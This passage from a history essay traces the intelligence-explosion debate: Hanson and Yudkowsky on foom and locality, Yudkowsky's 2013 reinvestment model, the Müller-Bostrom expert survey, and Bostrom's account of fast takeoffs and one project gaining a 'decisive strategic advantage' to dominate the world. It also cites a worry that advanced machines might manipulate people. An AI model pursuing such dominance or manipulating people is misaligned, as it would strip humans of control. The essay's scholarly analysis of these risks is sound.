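Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself but soon ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Hanson took Eurisko's failure as support for his view, while Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had been accumulating knowledge for years without taking off.

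They also disagreed about chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but no science. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how much a modest change in brain design can do. In a post written after the debate, Hanson attributed the gap to culture. He argued that once people had language, they could accumulate one another's discoveries, and chimpanzees could not copy enough of these to catch up. He added that the general advantages of software did not help Yudkowsky's case, because all the competing teams would have them.

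Hanson said that most senior AI researchers thought a foom very unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he would like to see a poll, and Hanson pointed to the AAAI panel. The audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, when more people were undecided. Hanson played down his win, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

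Two years later Yudkowsky restated his side in a long technical report. In his forum announcement, *New report*, he described it as a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate. The report refers readers to Chalmers and to Muehlhauser and Salamon for a general overview, but it addresses the question they had left aside.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed that question as how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. If a system uses its intelligence to become larger, faster or better designed, how much more intelligence does it gain, and how much can it gain by doing so again? He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to through fission in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in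 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled only every two minutes because some of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

The comparison gave him three cases:

- With k below 1, better minds find it so much harder to improve further that progress fizzles out.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
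- With k well above 1 and little delay, one AI rewrites its software or rents more computers, and can use each gain at once without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

A simple equation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Yudkowsky, shows how much depends on the returns. Let I be a system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^a

One unit of time is how long the first doubling would take at the initial pace. The solution is I = e^t if a = 1, and I = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1−a)) otherwise.

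| a | Solution | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 18 | 198 |
| 1 | e^t | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

When a is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When a is above 1, the doublings get shorter and the equation reaches infinity at a finite time (t = 2 in the third row and t = 1 in the fourth), so some physical limit would have to stop real growth before then. Ord's model has the same form, with a equal to 1 + λ − β.

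### Brains, chess and chips

Yudkowsky relied most on evidence from human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next step, to modern humans, took about 1.8 million. He argued that if brains got much harder to improve as they got better, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

He had made a version of that argument in 2008. A newer one concerns the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with fewer cells. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would shrink the brain to save energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better brain design must therefore have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky conceded that we can infer very little from this about how much more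 worthwhile it became.

Competition among early humans may have come to depend more and more on intelligence, so that stronger selection hid the diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, but thought there was a limit to how much this could hide. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and the chance falls in proportion to the benefit. If each improvement had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, most would have disappeared and evolution would have stalled. This is a good argument about reproductive benefits, which are not the same as gains in thinking. As he acknowledged, someone slightly cleverer than a rival may win a mate without being much better at solving problems.

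Chess shows how much software can matter. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, at 2.4 billion operations per second. The standard rating formula predicts that a player 500 points ahead will score about 95%. Better algorithms were clearly possible, but people wrote them, so the example doesn't show that a chess program could have found them.

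Yudkowsky used Moore's law as a case where research costs and results had both grown exponentially. Intel's spending on chip development kept rising, but the power of its chips doubled faster. If the engineers ran on the chips they designed, the result would be the speed explosion of his 1996 essay. He now wrote this as the differential equation y′ = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. He did not rely on this scenario, because he expected an AI to improve its software and take over existing computers rather than wait for new ones.

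### Whose trend to extend

In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. In his report, he connected this to the work of the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, governments had relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once they tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of behaviour and not only the observed patterns. Yudkowsky thought that growth rates measured while human brains did all the research would similarly stop holding once better brains arrived.

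Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who extrapolates from similar past events picks different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online commentator chose failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky admitted that his alternative, a complicated causal model, is hard to fit to scarce data.

In "Foom Debate, Again" (February 2013), Hanson answered an earlier version of this complaint. He denied believing in a hidden law that made all growth transitions alike. He took from past transitions only a weak starting estimate that such events are rare and that their gains have been spread more and more equally. He granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But dozens of new factors had come and gone in the history of growth, and he thought economists' tested concepts were a better guide to the next one than concepts invented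 for the purpose.

Yudkowsky's remedy was for each side to write down its curves for how output depends on investment, say which historical observations rule out which curves, and calculate what the remaining ones imply. Others could then compare the theories in a common model and eventually put probabilities on the answers. He expected even a successful model to settle only a handful of yes-or-no questions.

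### One intelligence explosion or many

Yudkowsky called locality "a key component" of his debate with Hanson. He asked why the most advanced country does not pull further and further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia because it could import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way because no human genes reached them.

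AI projects would be more like species, and a local takeoff more likely, if there are few of them, if they keep their results secret, and if their systems are too different to exchange improvements. They would be more like countries, and a global takeoff more likely, if designs converge and an AI gains more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself. Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently high returns would outweigh these factors. For example, if a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in time.

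Suppose two projects follow the same curve from the illustrative equation, and the second is always 0.1 units of time behind. When a = 1, the leader stays about 10.5% ahead forever. When a = 0.5, its proportional lead shrinks towards zero. When a = 2, the leader is twice as capable as its rival when its own capability reaches 10, and eleven times as capable when it reaches 100. So high returns can turn a small head start into a decisive one, but only if the second project learns nothing from the first, and Hanson argued that it would learn a great deal.

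Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he expected high returns. But he had come to think a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", both because chess programs had improved faster since their developers began to share code and because Hanson had argued that designs would converge. He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it, for instance if a well-funded project with good aims gained enough of a lead.

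### Readers of the e-book

The 2013 e-book collected this technical report, the blog posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The Swedish mathematician and statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the e-book on his blog in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He judged Sotala's summary competent and fair but thought it added very little, and he regretted that mainstream discussion almost entirely ignored both debaters.

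Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing. As a statistician, he thought Hanson had too few growth transitions to extrapolate from and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. But he took seriously Hanson's objection that Engelbart's tools, such as the word processor, had helped people make better tools without setting off an explosion. His first answer was that writing might be only 2% of research, so even a perfect word processor could save no more than that, whereas an AI's thinking might be 90%. He then asked whether the remaining 10% would eventually hold up the AI in the same way, and was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered this. Muehlhauser and Salamon had described the same bottleneck.

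The growth model Ord sets out partly provides what Yudkowsky asked for, because data on past research can help show whether λ is larger than β. But the model covers only the returns on additional minds, and Yudkowsky thought that larger, faster and above all better-designed minds would matter more.

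## The expert survey and Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2012 to 2015

During the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky wished for a poll of AI researchers. Bostrom and Vincent Müller, another philosopher at Oxford, began one the next year, partly to provide material for a book Bostrom was writing. They reported the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016).

### The questionnaire

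Müller and Bostrom emailed a short online questionnaire to about 550 people and sent two reminders. They chose four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized
- participants in two Oxford conferences in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and one on its risks
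- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a society of published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked three questions about the future:

1. If science continues without major disruption, by what year would you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine exists?
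2. If such a machine will exist at some point, how likely is it that machines far better than any person at most professions will follow within 2 years, and within 30 years?
3. On the same assumption, how likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"?

The table gives the median answers to the first two.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
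|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Oxford conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance is eight to ten years earlier than the median for any group except the Oxford one. People from the Oxford conferences, who were mostly committed to building general AI, supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never". Seven people gave that answer for the 50% chance and 28, about one in six, for the 90% chance. If "never" counted as later than any year, the median of 2075 for the 90% chance would move later.

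When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, none of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, Hanson's favoured route, but 46% of the Oxford group did.

### How soon superintelligence would follow

The answers about superintelligence bear most directly on takeoff. The typical respondent thought it 90% likely that the step from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take more than two years, and 75% likely that it would take less than thirty. That is close to Chalmers's "within decades" and far from a foom lasting days. The most-cited authors were more cautious, giving only a 50% chance that it would take less than thirty years. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect the step to take less than thirty years, which describes the whole sample much better than it describes this group.

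A foom would produce superintelligence well within two years, so a consistent estimate of its probability can't be higher than the estimate for superintelligence within two years. The median of that estimate among the most-cited authors was 5%, so their typical member could have given a foom at most a 5% chance. In 2008 Hanson had put the chance of a sudden leap by a single AI below 1%, and believed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The survey is compatible with Hanson's figure and suggests that few leading researchers would have accepted Yudkowsky's, although 29 people is a small sample.

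The answers don't show what respondents thought about locality, because respondents weren't asked how many projects would share in the advance. Someone who expected superintelligence within two years might have imagined one secret project or, like Hanson, a whole economy doubling every few months. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Tom Dietterich, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Dietterich thought the chief danger was that such machines would manipulate people, but he doubted this would happen because it would require "the collusion of multiple HLMIs owned by different people/organizations". He assumed, without giving a reason, that there would be several competing systems.

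Respondents gave an average probability of 52% to the two good outcomes for humanity, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an existential catastrophe. The average for catastrophe was 24% in the Oxford group and 8% among the most-cited authors.

### Problems with the survey

People who think the subject is confused may be less likely to answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To test for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no sign that the missing respondents would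 have given later dates, though they acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The sample also left out the 25 people who still had not replied.

An earlier poll shows how much the audience and the wording can matter. Many prominent AI researchers attended a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. "Every aspect" is a harder target than "most professions", but the gap between the two polls is very large.

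Respondents raised other objections in the published comments. Mark Bishop pointed out that separate machines might each master one profession without any machine being able to do most of them. Rolf Pfeifer expected the professions themselves to have changed completely by then. Tom Ziemke found it odd that people who doubted such machines were possible had to assume they would exist, and thought this would make the answers hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance, but they conceded they should have specified what "most" meant.

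They defended the survey by saying they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce well-founded forecasts. They still concluded that the answers were reason enough to study the risks of superintelligence. They also made a more modest argument, which did not depend on the survey, that nobody has a compelling reason to expect either that progress will stop or that superintelligence will be good for people.

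### Later surveys and AI in 2026

The research group AI Impacts later put similar questions to much larger samples of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level, which is between the two figures from a decade earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions described nearly the same event but produced answers 69 years apart, so the objections to Müller and Bostrom's wording were substantive.

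By late 2026, AI had partly met their definition. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3%. That is still less than half, and the index covers only work that can be done on a computer. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) wrote that AI systems from two companies had proved VP ≠ VNP that month, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Because AI can outdo the best mathematicians on some problems but still fails at most freelance jobs, it is hard to say when the two-year and thirty-year periods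 should begin.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the survey only to show that the subject deserved a closer look. He thought the respondents had given too little weight to late dates for human-level AI and to superintelligence arriving soon afterwards. He also described Hanson's growth eras and calculated from them that another jump of the same size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. But he placed little weight on the pattern and based his case on other grounds.

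That case starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so it is roughly the inverse of Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment. If both double, progress continues at the same speed. Recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation true, so the equation alone is not evidence for anything. Bostrom's argument depends on how he expects each quantity to change once an AI reaches human level.

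Bostrom expected optimization power to rise as a promising system attracted more researchers and money. Later, the system would reach what he called the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

Bostrom imagined a system that doubles in capability every 18 months under constant outside effort, which means that its recalcitrance falls as its intelligence rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, when the system's own effort is added to the outsiders', the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. The first row of the table shows this case. The other two rows, which are not in Bostrom's book, start from the same crossover but change how recalcitrance behaves afterwards.

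| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

In all three cases the first doubling is faster than before, so someone watching a real system pass the crossover could not easily tell which path it was on. Bostrom took his 18 months from the historical growth of computing power. He conceded in an endnote that the chip industry's spending had also grown, which makes that history weaker evidence that recalcitrance falls.

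Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and the AI might leap past people when someone found it. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a system that ran on a personal computer. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could work through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

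Readers challenged the last two reasons in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014). One asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and why its makers would not already be using plenty of cheap hardware. The objection has held up well, since developers later trained language models on much of the internet's text, using very large numbers of chips, long before those models could do most human jobs.

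### Fast takeoffs and decisive leads

Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties and try out different policies. In a fast one, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely but did not rule out a slow one. Each period ends when a machine is far more capable than all of humanity combined, a much higher threshold than the survey's.

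Bostrom treated locality as a related but distinct question and gave it its own chapter. He asked whether one project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for it to dominate the world. For evidence he looked at six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and the first human spaceflight. The runner-up was between one month and five years behind the leader. Gaps like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so a fast takeoff would probably have one winner and a slow one would have many participants.

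A moderate takeoff might or might not give one project a decisive lead. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. This is Yudkowsky's point that accelerating growth can turn a small head start into a decisive one. Bostrom added that an AI's parts, unlike a company's employees, would have no reason to leak its secrets, but that a thief could carry off the whole program on a portable drive.

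The gap between leading AI projects has lately been at the short end of Bostrom's range. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied the record set by Anthropic's earlier that month. But both companies have stronger unreleased models, and Bostrom expected the gap to widen only after the crossover.

Bostrom thanked both Hanson and Yudkowsky for discussions, but his notes rarely refer to their 2008 exchange. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk for the idea that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, and cited the 2013 report as a more recent treatment. In another note, he credited Yudkowsky with a similar example of self-improvement at constant recalcitrance. The source is probably "Sustained Strong Recursion", one of Yudkowsky's posts from the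 debate. He cited a 1998 paper by Hanson on growth after the arrival of digital minds. In his notes on whether a frontrunner would pull ahead, he cited economists who study firms and the spread of technology, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky.

### Hanson's reply and the reviews

In a July 2014 blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", Hanson wrote that Bostrom hardly mentioned his main objection to foom, and that among a few dozen reviews he had found only two that did, both by readers on the website Goodreads. He asked how one small project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world was already innovating as well as it could. He argued that better software might help produce still better software, but that it would do so outside the project too, and that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would lose the income from selling them.

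Hanson thought that "intelligence" was a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, and that a small team could not improve thousands of parts at once. He compared Bostrom's scenario to a person in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square. But he could see how brain emulation might bring a sudden gain, since an emulation that almost works is of little use.

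Hanson also pointed out that Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff shows humanity's combined ability as a flat line. Bostrom deliberately fixed it at the 2014 level as a yardstick, but a project that passes this line has overtaken the world of 2014, not the world it is competing with. The historical gaps don't answer Hanson either, because they show how far one weapons programme can lead another, and he was asking how a project could outgrow an entire economy. His timing now looks poor, since he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

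Hanson later listed fifteen arguments against a local explosion in his book *The Age of Em*, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argued, among other things, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader that the works he cited often gave weaker support than his confident wording suggested.

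In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman expressed part of the disagreement as a condition on Bostrom's model, namely whether an AI improves faster by rewriting itself or by earning money to buy what others have made. If trade is faster, the AI's progress depends on the wider economy's, and a single winner is unlikely. If the most valuable improvements are those the AI must make for itself and can keep secret, one project could pull well ahead of the others.

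Academic reviewers gave the issue less space. Brundage (2015) discussed it most fully, in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal Futures. He thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the subject, but had "hardly" settled whether one project could take over, which depends on how innovation works. He quoted Hanson's remark that "there's no one place to improve" intelligence. He also cited Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that the growing complexity that limits human minds might limit machines too. Grace's and Bengio's doubts are about speed, and would apply even if every project worked together.

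Better-known critics wrote about other things. The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that AI was a tool and not a threat. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, replied to both in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It credited Searle with drawing out ambiguities in the concepts of mind and subjectivity, and Brooks with dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that both men "scarcely intersect" with Bostrom's ideas. On Searle's subject, at least, Bostrom had taken no position, since he defined superintelligence by what a system can do and left open whether it would be conscious.
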